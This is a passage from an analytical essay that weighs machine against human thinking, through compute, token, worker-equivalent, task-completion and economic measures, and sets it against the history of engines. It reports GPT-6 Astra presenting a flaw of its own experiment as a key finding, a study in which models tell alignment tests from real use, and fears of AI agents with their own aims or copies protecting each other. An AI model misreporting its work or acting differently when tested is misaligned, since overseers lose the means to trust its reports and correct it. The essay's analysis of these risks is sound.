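The table applies this to eight billion brains, starting from the end of 2025. One column shows the results if capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, a little faster than the tripling Epoch AI estimates for 2025. The other shows the results if it only doubles each year.

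| Operations per second to match one brain | Brains' total ÷ machines' total, end of 2025 | Crossing point at 3.3-fold growth | Crossing point at twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 4 | Early 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 10¹⁵ | 400 | About the end of 2030 | Mid-2034 |
| 10¹⁷ | 40,000 | Late 2034 | 2041 |

At the faster rate, each tenfold increase in the brain estimate delays the crossing point by 1.9 years, so the date varies by nearly eight years across Carlsmith's range. Counting only the chips that were running would delay it by at most five months. If growth has continued at 3.3-fold a year through this year, machines now have about four-fifths of the brains' total on the lowest brain estimate and less than 1 per cent on the middle one.

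The later dates also depend on spending that may never happen. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output, and reports that chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, spending would have to grow about 2.5-fold a year for capacity to grow 3.3-fold. It would reach around 40 per cent of today's world output by 2030 and about 17 times today's world output by 2034. The middle and upper rows of that column are therefore possible only if the economy grows enormously first or chips improve much faster than they have.

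A count of operations is also a poor measure of how much capacity goes to anything like thinking. Meta used perhaps half of its AI chips in mid-2025 to choose advertisements and posts for people's feeds, and brains use much of their capacity for balance, vision and breathing. Better software can also make the same chip do far more. The blogger caseymilkweed notes in *Compute as People* that the price of running a model of about GPT-4's ability fell from roughly $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in under two years. Cheaper hardware and competition explain some of that 400-fold fall, but chips improving by 30 per cent a year explain very little.

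### Words and tokens

Another approach is to measure the machines' output. Thompson (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, projected in February that by June 2026 AI models would produce more words a day than all people speak and write.

He based his estimate for people on a study in which 2,197 participants spoke an average of about 13,000 words a day. He added 3,000 words for typing and other writing, then multiplied by 8.3 billion people and by 1.33 tokens per word to get about 176 trillion tokens a day. His projections for machines imply about 60 trillion tokens a day at the end of 2025, growing tenfold each year. At that rate, machines would reach 176 trillion in a little under six months. If their output only tripled in 2026, they would reach it at the end of the year.

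This is a projection, and the company figures Thompson has collected since then don't settle whether it came true. Google reported processing about 107 trillion tokens a day in May 2026, and the total for China had reached 140 trillion a day in March. Most of those tokens are input. Thompson assumes that a quarter are output, which gives about 62 trillion a day for Google and China together, roughly a third of the human total. OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers would add an unknown amount.

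His comparison also includes machine reasoning but leaves out human thinking, since he counts only what people say or write. Many AI models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which takes 10 to 40 times as many tokens per question, and he counts all of it. If he counted only final answers, machines would be much further behind.

Even a fair count of words would be a poor measure of thought. Thompson lists an OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days. If a quarter of them were output, that employee's agents produced as many words a day as about 236,000 people. OpenAI still needs other staff, so the agents can't have done anything close to the work of that many people.

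### Worker-equivalents

To measure work more directly, some writers convert chips into the number of people whose jobs they could do. Two bloggers have published estimates of about 7 million and 8 million people. Neither estimate comes from a research institute, and one of the bloggers uses a pseudonym, so the figures are mainly useful for showing what the conversion involves.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post on the personal blog 01.me, defines a digital employee as an AI agent that produces 100 tokens a second for 40 hours a week. It then calculates how many of them the world's computing power could support in early 2026.

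1. The world has 6 million AI chips of the H200 type, and 60 per cent of them run models for users, which leaves 3.6 million.
2. A group of eight chips can produce 3,000 tokens a second, but operators keep half of that in reserve for busy periods.
3. The remaining 1,500 tokens a second support 15 digital employees.
4. The 450,000 groups therefore support about 6.8 million.

The blog compares this with a billion knowledge workers, which makes the machine share 0.7 per cent. An estimate based on AI companies' revenue gives about 8 million instead, and one based on the electricity supply gives 15 million.

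caseymilkweed used data from METR, an organisation that gave people and AI models the same software tasks to do. On tasks that the models could complete, about $80 of AI use replaced 13 hours of human work. That is roughly $6 an hour, about what it costs to rent an H100 for half an hour, so one chip does the work of two people. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 could then replace 8 million workers, or about 1 per cent of knowledge workers.

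The two results describe different years, so they don't independently confirm each other. Both also use chip counts well below Epoch AI's newer estimate of 12 to 16 million running at the end of 2025. With that estimate, 01.me's conversion gives 14 to 18 million workers and caseymilkweed's gives 24 to 32 million. These figures treat an H200 as equivalent to an H100 because the two have the same peak speed.

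Both calculations also compare machines that run all 168 hours of the week with people who work 40. The machines could therefore cover 4.2 times as many jobs, which raises the range to between about 57 and 134 million, or 6 to 13 per cent of knowledge workers. The estimates were probably several times too low on their own assumptions.

Those assumptions favor the machines in a more important way. 01.me counts an agent as an employee because it produces tokens at a steady rate, whether or not anyone can use the result. caseymilkweed counts only tasks that models already complete, then applies the same rate to everything knowledge workers do. Based on these conversions, caseymilkweed expected enough capacity to replace all knowledge workers by 2027 if costs kept falling tenfold a year, while 01.me expects it in 2030.

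OpenAI has compared how long agents run with how long people work in its own research organisation. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that until June 2026 agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. In October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). Machines have therefore passed people in running time in at least one workplace, but an hour of running time may produce nothing useful.

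### Tasks done to a professional standard

The most direct way to deal with useless output is to check it. OpenAI's second report on the subject, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates how often agents finish tasks from researchers without anyone stepping in. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

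Some of the improvement may have come from the researchers, who changed which tasks they delegated and may have learned to choose better. The 46 per cent is also a share of delegated tasks, not of all research. If researchers delegated a third of their tasks of that length, for example, agents would complete about 15 per cent of all such tasks on their own.

In October, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its everyday work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. It tried to hold the models to the standard it expects of its own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. An employee who handed in any of that work would have had to revise it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra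 allowed the models it was testing so few tokens that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models.

In November Epoch AI published results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores.

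As the October scores show, a model can meet 65 per cent of the requirements and still complete none of the tasks. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65 per cent of the time, it meets all ten in about 1 per cent of attempts. At 95 per cent per requirement it completes about 60 per cent of the tasks, and at 99 per cent about 90 per cent. Real requirements are not independent, and the last few are often the hardest. But the example shows how steady improvement on individual requirements could produce a fairly sudden rise in the number of completed tasks, which is one reason to expect employers to delegate little for a long time and then a great deal.

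The share also depends on who picks the tasks. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Machines will keep scoring poorly on a test that drops the tasks they have mastered. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose difficult work in fields such as chip design, law and trading, and the best model scored 12 per cent. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, the top score for multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting was 75.5 per cent. Mercor sells expert help with training and testing AI, so it isn't neutral. Both scores could be accurate, but neither test samples tasks in proportion to how often people do them.

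Anthropic's measure of its own AI research comes closer to showing how much thinking machines do. Anthropic weights tasks by the human working time they take and calculates the share that Claude "led", meaning that the model completed most of the task from a broad request while a person supervised. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. One weakness is that Claude supplied some of the ratings itself. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

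### Economic value

If prices reflected how useful each piece of thinking was, they would solve much of the problem, because an economist could add a legal opinion to a weather forecast in dollars. Machines are far behind people by this measure. 01.me puts the annual revenue of AI services in early 2026 at about $90 billion and the pay of the world's knowledge workers at $50 to 70 trillion, over 500 times as much. AI revenue has grown very quickly since then, and Anthropic's alone rose from a yearly rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. But even a tenfold rise in the total would leave it below 2 per cent of knowledge workers' pay.

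However, revenue is a misleading measure of how much thinking machines do, because they lower its price. If the price of an answer falls by 90 per cent and people ask for five times as many, revenue halves. The opposite mistake is to value every machine answer at what a person would have charged, as in Shulman's $44 billion figure.

Spending on AI inside companies has the same problem as a measure. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, which is consistent with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Nobody at OpenAI has suggested that research became four times as productive in those two months. A better test is what people would give up to keep using AI. In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would trade 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months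 of access to the best agents. That is a large sacrifice, but the question was hypothetical, so respondents didn't have to live with the result.

| Measure | Where | Latest figure | Have machines passed people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | World | A few dozen computers can add faster than everyone alive | Yes, decades ago |
| Agents' running time | OpenAI's research organisation | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher in October 2026 | Yes, in June 2026 |
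| Words produced | World | Projected to match people by June 2026 | Perhaps, but the published figures don't confirm it |
| Operations per second | World | Between a quarter and a 40,000th of all brains at the end of 2025 | Probably not |
| Worker-equivalents | World | 1 to 13 per cent of knowledge workers | No |
| Share of research, by working time | Anthropic | 26 per cent in August 2026 | No |
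| Tasks up to an employee's standard | Epoch AI's own work | None of six models met the standard in November 2026 | No |
| Economic value | World | Under 1 per cent of knowledge workers' pay in early 2026 | No |

Machines have scored highest on measures of activity and lowest on measures of finished work, much as the tractor on the hypothetical farm had most of the power but did few kinds of job.

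### The arithmetic objection

The first row of the table supports an objection to all such comparisons. At the speeds in Sandberg's example of adding up a thousand numbers, 23 computers could add faster than all eight billion people on Earth. Machines passed the human total for calculation long ago and people who calculated for a living lost their occupation, yet world output kept growing at about the same rate as before. The objection is that if overtaking people at one kind of thinking had so little effect, there is no reason to expect overtaking them at the rest to have much more.

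Rob Wiblin put a version of this to Shulman in an interview for 80,000 Hours. Shulman answered that calculation is only one input. People had far more of it, but the other kinds of thinking and work they combined it with did not keep up, so each extra calculation was worth less. By contrast, he said, when a country's population doubles and its people have had time to build the extra equipment, output roughly doubles or more, because every kind of human ability has doubled at once.

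He also roughly estimated how limited computers have been. Historically, each doubling of the amount of computing has raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. A billionfold increase in computing is about 30 doublings, so at that rate revenue would double only six times, a 64-fold rise. He expects the fraction to rise from a fifth to one or more as computers learn to do more of the economy's tasks.

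Machines' total computing power was also small until recently. Shulman counts an H100 as about one brain, in the middle of Carlsmith's range, so adding 10 million of them to eight billion brains increases the world's computing by about an eighth of 1 per cent. Earlier computers were closer to ant brains, so there was no reason to expect that doubling them would double the economy.

This is a good answer to the objection, and people can check its prediction. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2025. Its computing capacity probably grew somewhat faster than OpenAI's, which grew about fourfold. Unless Anthropic's capacity also grew tenfold, its revenue more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. One fast-growing firm is weak evidence, since some of its customers would otherwise have paid a rival. A fair test would need revenue and computing data for the whole industry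 over several years.

The comparison with population is imperfect, though, because a new person can do physical work as well as think, while a new chip adds only thinking. If the economy also needs physical work, thinking as a whole could turn out to be one input among several, like arithmetic.

### Why the returns to thinking could level off

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, by an AI researcher and an economist (Kording and Marinescu, 2025), builds a model around that possibility. The model divides production into a physical sector and an intelligence sector, each with its own workers and equipment. Intelligence tasks are those that can be done remotely. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though they involve thinking, because a person has to be there.

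The economy then combines the two. A simple version of the kind of formula they use is

output = (½P^ρ + ½I^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where P is physical production, I is intelligence production and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero the two are complements, and when it is between zero and one they are substitutes. The table holds physical production at 1 and increases only the intelligence.

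| Intelligence production | Output if complements (ρ = −1) | Output if substitutes (ρ = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 266 |

With complements, output never reaches 2, no matter how much thinking the machines add. The mason's workshop had the same limit, because the formula is the same when ρ is −1. With substitutes, output rises without limit. Kording and Marinescu use complements as their main case, with a value that other economists estimated for workers and equipment in manufacturing.

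They give examples to show why the two might be complements. Better teaching materials help, but pupils still need a teacher and a classroom, and districts that taught remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic did significantly worse. A smarter controller can reduce a car factory's waste but can't push its machines past their mechanical limits. They also cite evidence that very intelligent people are not proportionately more successful, and that each additional researcher now contributes less to science than earlier ones.

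That evidence is suggestive, but it mostly comes from small differences in ability between people, or from adding more people of similar ability, so it may be a poor guide to the effects of thinking that is a thousand times as abundant. Shulman accepts that some returns fall steeply. He thinks an economy a trillion times as large might extend local weather forecasts by only a week or so, because weather is chaotic. He replies that his argument depends only on machines matching the best people and being easy to copy.

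In the model, machines take over intelligence tasks first, because AI gets cheaper much faster than physical equipment does, and people move into physical work. Wages rise at first as thinking gets cheaper, then fall as more workers crowd into the physical sector. If AI capacity doubles every six months, however, wages rise throughout the automation and then level off. Wages can't fall unless the intelligence sector's share of employment does. The recent fall in American white-collar employment is consistent with a decline in that share, but it doesn't imply that wages will fall, because the share can fall without wages falling.

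Everything in the left-hand column also depends on physical production staying at its current level. If machines learn to design and run better robots, physical production grows and the ceiling rises. Kording and Marinescu expect robots to improve much more slowly than software. Shulman expects cheap machine thinking to also speed up the building of machines, and imagines enough energy for 10,000 human-sized robots per person. The disagreement is mostly about robots and factories, so counting chips, words or worker-equivalents won't settle it.

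AI research is a small early example because it requires both thinking and a scarce resource, computing power for experiments. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that agents do worst, and expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other obstacles shrink. METR examined Anthropic's progress in October 2026 and, according to The Rundown AI, estimated that its models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase, but it had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. By the mason's formula, Anthropic would get a speed-up of 1.9 if agents did 47 per cent of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest.

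## What the comparison with muscle leaves out

Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research has no close parallel in the history of engines, because people worked out every improvement to engines themselves. Replacing thought also differs from replacing muscle in other ways, some of which suggest a larger or faster change than the industrial record does, and others a slower one.

### Who guides the machine

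Engines supply force, but someone has to direct it. DeLong (2015) argues in *What would “peak human” look like?* that this is why centuries of machinery did not make workers worthless. Every source of power from the horse to the jet engine, and every device for handling materials from the potter's wheel to the assembly line, needed a "cybernetic control mechanism" to keep it on course. Human brains were far better at this than anything else, so each new machine created demand for people.

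A Connecticut textile mill paid its weavers mainly for attention rather than force. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, quotes an 1895 account of an electric motor there that ran 1,200 looms on about 155 horsepower. That is 96 watts a loom, roughly what one person can deliver by hand. A weaver who minded four of these looms would have directed the power of about four people while supplying almost none of it.

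If machines can also supply attention, this reason for expecting good wages disappears. DeLong adds that the usual argument for expecting new jobs applies equally to horses, which were displaced anyway.

One reply is that machines began taking over control long before AI. The Computer History Museum's *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs* lists telephone operators, fire stokers, meter readers and bus conductors among the people who once ran partly automated systems by hand. Even toasters often needed someone to switch them off in 1930. Most people still found work as these jobs disappeared, but each device, such as the thermostat that replaced a stoker, took over only one kind of decision, and people moved to jobs that required decisions the device couldn't make.

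Another reply is that people will shift to supervising AI. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, based on work with Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan predicts that most human tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control. He points to the Industrial Revolution as an earlier time when the meaning of work changed almost completely. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that industrialisation mostly mechanised manual and very repetitive tasks. Work is now much more varied and intellectual, and Narayanan expects AI to automate many kinds of it, so the Industrial Revolution is a weaker precedent than it looks.

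Crawford, in *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, takes the same idea to its conclusion. Programmers become leaders of AI teams, then many more people become chief executives, and finally humanity serves as the "board of directors for the economy". The last step gives people control, but their income would come from ownership, so it would not help someone who owns nothing and lives on wages.

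### AI research done by AI

Steam engines helped to make more engines by pumping water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but they could not design better engines. AI produces thinking, which is one of the main things needed to improve AI.

Whether this leads to runaway progress depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research, a system twice as capable does it twice as fast, and the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. If each further doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and progress keeps accelerating. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though each system speeds up the research. A shortage of computing power for experiments, or of people for the tasks AI can't do, would make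 acceleration harder to sustain.

The most striking new evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives figures for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, reports that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

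These figures are logarithms of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has at each step. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity used to fall by 2 per cent a year and now falls by 14 per cent. Nine months at the new rate would reduce loss by more than the previous three or four years did.

AI may have caused some of this, but there is a more ordinary explanation. A forum commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power it had been unable to exploit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. If this account is right,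 the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has caught up, whereas strong feedback should keep it going. The data cover less than a year, which is too short to distinguish the two. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the break is a measurement artefact. He doubts it, but the sample of code is small.

Other measures of ability do not show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has suggested that the mismatch could arise because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, but this is only a hypothesis. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did find strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

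In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist uses the timing of speedups at two companies to question how much AI is accelerating its own development. OpenAI's progress on one index became about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's progress also became about twice as fast in late 2025, and many people credited its coding agents. But each company sped up only once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. This is a good objection to treating every acceleration as evidence that AI is improving itself.

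Direct estimates of how much AI helps researchers are also uncertain. In July, METR (2026) cited self-reported productivity gains of around two and four times and urged a lot of caution about both. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that coding agents alone plausibly more than double the output of Anthropic's researchers, because the company's contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. But by the mason's formula, coding eight times as fast would double the pace of research only if coding had taken up 57 per cent of researchers' time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) produced the 1.9-fold estimate, but much of its redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

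AI is probably speeding up AI research already, but the public evidence does not show that this feedback can sustain itself. Developers also have some choice about how far to let it run. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and wrote that developers must avoid letting AI build better AI (recursive self-improvement) without human oversight.

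### Robots that build robots

Faster AI research would not immediately produce more houses or power stations, because machines would also have to do the physical work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a second loop, in which robots run factories that make more robots. They expect it to start later than the software loop because records of office work are plentiful, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect.

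It would also run more slowly. Once a company has trained a powerful AI system, it can run millions of copies, but it would need years to build millions of robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubles about every two years and that the efficiency of algorithms doubles at least once a year. Together, these amount to a doubling every eight months or less. They guess that robots take one to four years to double.

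Davidson and Hadshar foresee a stage, before robots can do everything, in which AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that an AI system could watch them work and advise them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate gains of about twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms and twofold from office workers switching to manual jobs, or about tenfold in all. That total seems generous, since part of the best firms' advantage comes from better equipment.

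At this stage the machine supplies the attention and people supply the manual labor, which reverses the arrangement DeLong describes. Pay for manual work might rise, but Davidson and Hadshar are less sure of this if many office workers move into it.

They then use two methods to estimate how quickly fully automated factories could double the number of robots. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, so they could reproduce those assets in two years. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. For the second method, they imagine a $100,000 robot that works day and night at the pace of a very productive person. It would do about $240,000 of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories lengthens this to one or two years, and removing the cost of human thinking shortens it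 to about one year.

The note's main estimate of the doubling time is about a year, but an appendix concludes that the first doublings would probably take "a few years". The most recent doubling in the number of robots took six years. The estimates also assume the hardest part, that robots can already do every job involved in making robots.

The loop would speed up as robots got cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar think the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the first doubling takes one year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, a 512-fold increase (nine doublings) would take just over five years. If the first doubling takes three years and the growth rate doubles after every five doublings, the same increase would take 21 years. Growth eventually becomes very fast in both cases, but people would have a generation to adjust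 in the second.

For the upper limit, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that self-reproducing machines might eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. That is close to Hanson's forecast for the next growth mode. The animals show that reproduction this fast is possible in nature, but machines would also need industrial plants such as steelworks to reproduce.

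### Machines with aims of their own

Engines could explode, but they had no aims. Horses had aims and sometimes bolted, but they couldn't plan to take control from their owners. In Grace's account, human thinking comes with a person who has goals and acts on them, while a software tool can supply thinking without any agenda. Companies are nevertheless turning AI into agents, because an agent that can do a whole job is worth more than a tool that someone has to operate.

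The human population can grow only as fast as people have children, but a company can start new agents almost at once. Grace notes that societies have often worried about large numbers of newcomers, and here nobody knows very well what the newcomers value. Grace doubts that any one of these changes alone would threaten human extinction. The danger is that most of the new thinking could end up under the control of agents whose aims are bad for people.

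Crawford answers that AI systems can check one another. One can test another's code or look for errors in its reports, and people can audit the systems and replace those that fail. He admits that copies of the same model might protect each other, so he wants people to use a variety of models.

Such checks work less well if an AI system can tell when it is being tested. METR's notes describe a November 2026 study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, who used AI agents to examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the test environment looked fake. Good behaviour in a test is now weaker evidence than it used to be, though people can still monitor what agents do in real work.

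We can't use the history of engines to estimate how likely such a loss of control is, because it contains no comparable case. If control were lost, people would also lose the protection they might otherwise get from votes and property.

### One brain's worth of thinking each

Grace also worries about what happens if people keep control of AI but share it very unequally. For example, a group of 1,000 people, each with one brain, might acquire machines that do as much thinking as 100,000 brains. If they share the machines equally, each person controls 101 brains' worth of thinking and nobody gains an advantage over the others.

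Suppose instead that ten people control 90 per cent of the machines. Each of them has about 9,000 brains' worth, while each of the other 990 has about 11, including their own. The 990 can use far more thinking than before, but their share of the group's total has fallen from 99 per cent to 11. They benefit from the larger amount when learning a language or trying to understand a medical diagnosis. In a lawsuit, a pay negotiation or an election campaign, the smaller share may matter more, because the other side can use its thinking against them.

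Crawford expects something closer to the equal case. He calculates that Americans use about 10 kilowatts of energy each, equivalent to 100 labourers working day and night, and projects that by roughly 2037 the country will have enough computing power for 100 AI assistants per person. But these figures are averages. The energy figure includes steelworks and airlines, so it doesn't mean that every American commands the work of 100 labourers.

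Muscle offers a better reason for optimism. Each person is also born with only one body's worth of strength, and engines made that strength almost irrelevant. Ordinary people did not lose political power as a result, and in Britain and the United States far more of them won the vote as industry grew.

One likely reason is that factory owners and governments still needed people. Workers could stop the machines by going on strike, and armies needed soldiers to use their weapons. This gave people bargaining power, which shrinks if AI can run the machines. The muscle precedent is therefore reassuring only as long as people have to guide the machines.

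### The slow electrification of factories

A machine that can do a job may still take decades to change how people work. The usual example is the electric motor, which was probably first used to drive factory machinery in 1883. In 1889, by Devine's figures, motors supplied about 0.3 per cent of the power for machinery in American factories. Steam still supplied around 80 per cent in 1900. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share at just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929.

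In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. At first, factory owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which left most of these problems in place. Some owners then gave each group of machines a motor and a short shaft. The greatest benefits came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could arrange the machines to suit the flow of materials and put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

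Rebuilding a factory that still worked was rarely worth the cost, so many owners waited. David (1990) wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

Besides electricity, David and Wright point to the end of mass immigration from Europe as a cause of the surge. Afterwards, industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher than ten years earlier. Higher wages gave employers more reason to make good use of each worker. Without that incentive, electrification might have taken even longer to pay off.

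Narayanan expects AI to follow a similar course. Developers have to turn a new model into a reliable product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. In 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but people used it in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan estimates that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which implies that people saved about a quarter of their time in the hours when they used AI.

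Narayanan also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect demand for radiologists to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, and does not attribute the continued demand to any particular ability that AI lacks.

### Whether software will spread faster

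An employer can start using AI without putting up a building, and some adoption in 2026 has been extremely fast, as Anthropic's revenue and the use of agents at OpenAI show. But OpenAI's staff are among the most eager adopters, and total employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI had not fallen by June.

The use of a technology can grow quickly while its overall effect comes slowly. Figures from Devine and from David and Wright imply that the capacity of electric motors in American factories grew about a thousandfold between 1889 and 1919, or 26 per cent a year, yet the surge in productivity was only beginning by the end of that period. If the use of AI tripled every year, it would grow a thousandfold in a little over six years, but organisations would still have to change how they work before they got the full benefit.

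The main weakness in the comparison with motors is that AI might help organizations adapt to using it. Unlike an electric motor, an AI system could redesign a company's procedures, train its staff and write the software it needs. A sufficiently capable agent could also fit into an existing job with little redesign, using the same email and documents as the person before it. New companies could build everything around AI from the start, much as new factories did with motors in the 1920s. None of this would do much to speed up legislation, safety trials or the growth of public trust.

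Crawford is enthusiastic about AI but thinks it will probably take decades to transform most of the economy, because people still have to adapt it to each new use. His earlier Roots of Progress article, *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), found that major technological transitions took decades or centuries even when they may have been inevitable.

Slow adoption is also weak evidence about the eventual size of the change. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, concedes that the two are probably closer to right about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but argues that AI could still do more than any earlier technology to change what it means to be human. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI will resemble the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity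 growth while it spread, but this effect faded once nearly everyone had it. Baily and colleagues consider AI's effect on innovation a crucial open question.

### Computers as the counterpart of steam

In *Industrialization/Computerization Analogies*, Gordon Worley compares the steam engine with the computer and transformative AI with the assembly line, and thinks other people have matched AI with the wrong invention. Steam engines and computers both began with few uses, then automated one important kind of work (textiles for steam engines, data processing for computers) and gradually spread to others. People mostly kept doing things in the old way, with more automation. The assembly line then changed how people organised the work, and Worley expects AI to do the same. Worley likens GPT-4 to Henry Ford's Highland Park factory.

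Unlike the usual comparison, this explains why decades of computing had only a modest effect on growth. It also suggests that change will be faster from here. If the slow early period began with the first electronic computers in the 1940s, much of it is already over. David and Wright drew a similar parallel between computers and dynamos in 1999, and saw signs that faster productivity growth was coming.

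The comparison is less convincing about workers. Worley expects people to lose their old jobs but find new and more productive ones, as they did with mass production. But assembly lines needed thousands of people to watch, handle and fit parts, so the precedent applies only if machines still need human attention.

In a reply to a reader, Worley accepts that this will end. Worley guesses that AI will make workers more productive for 15 to 30 years, until the economy has grown enough to afford AI that can replace them completely, after which "AI eats everything". The cost argument looks doubtful for office work, because even a few dozen AI chips already cost less per hour than a well-paid professional. The delay is more likely to come from what AI can't yet do and from how slowly organisations change.

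### Manual work that machines still cannot do

Machines have not fully replaced muscle. Crawford observes that they still can't do all the physical tasks that people do, or even all those that horses do. He gives no data, but his observation fits the estimates for muscle, in which the world's total muscle work has fallen by only about a tenth since 1971. Engines transformed the world without taking over every physical task, so AI would not need to take over every kind of thinking to do the same.

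The survival of some manual work does not show that a similar remainder of mental work will always protect people. Many of the remaining manual tasks, such as folding clothes, picking soft fruit or rewiring an old house, take very little force, and industrial robots are easily strong enough for them. The hard parts are recognising objects, judging how to grip them and coping with surprises, as well as building good hands.

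Part of what looks like a limit on machine muscle may therefore be a limit on machine thinking. If so, better AI will reduce the remaining manual work too. Davidson and Hadshar give reasons to expect robots to lag, though, which suggest that this will take longer than automating office work. For now, this lag slows the change and favours people who work with their hands.

The table shows how each difference should change a forecast based only on the history of engines.

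| Difference from engines | Size of the change | Suddenness | Outlook for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may not need people to guide them | Larger | Little effect | Worse |
| AI does part of AI research | Larger | More sudden, if feedback outpaces the growing difficulty of research | Worse, with less time to adjust |
| Robots may build robots | Much larger | Slower than the software loop, then possibly very fast | Perhaps better for manual workers at first, then worse |
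| AI agents may have their own aims | Larger, and possibly disastrous | More sudden, because agents are quick to copy | Worse, even for people with savings and votes |
| A few people may control most machine thinking | Little effect | Little effect | Worse, through weaker bargaining power |
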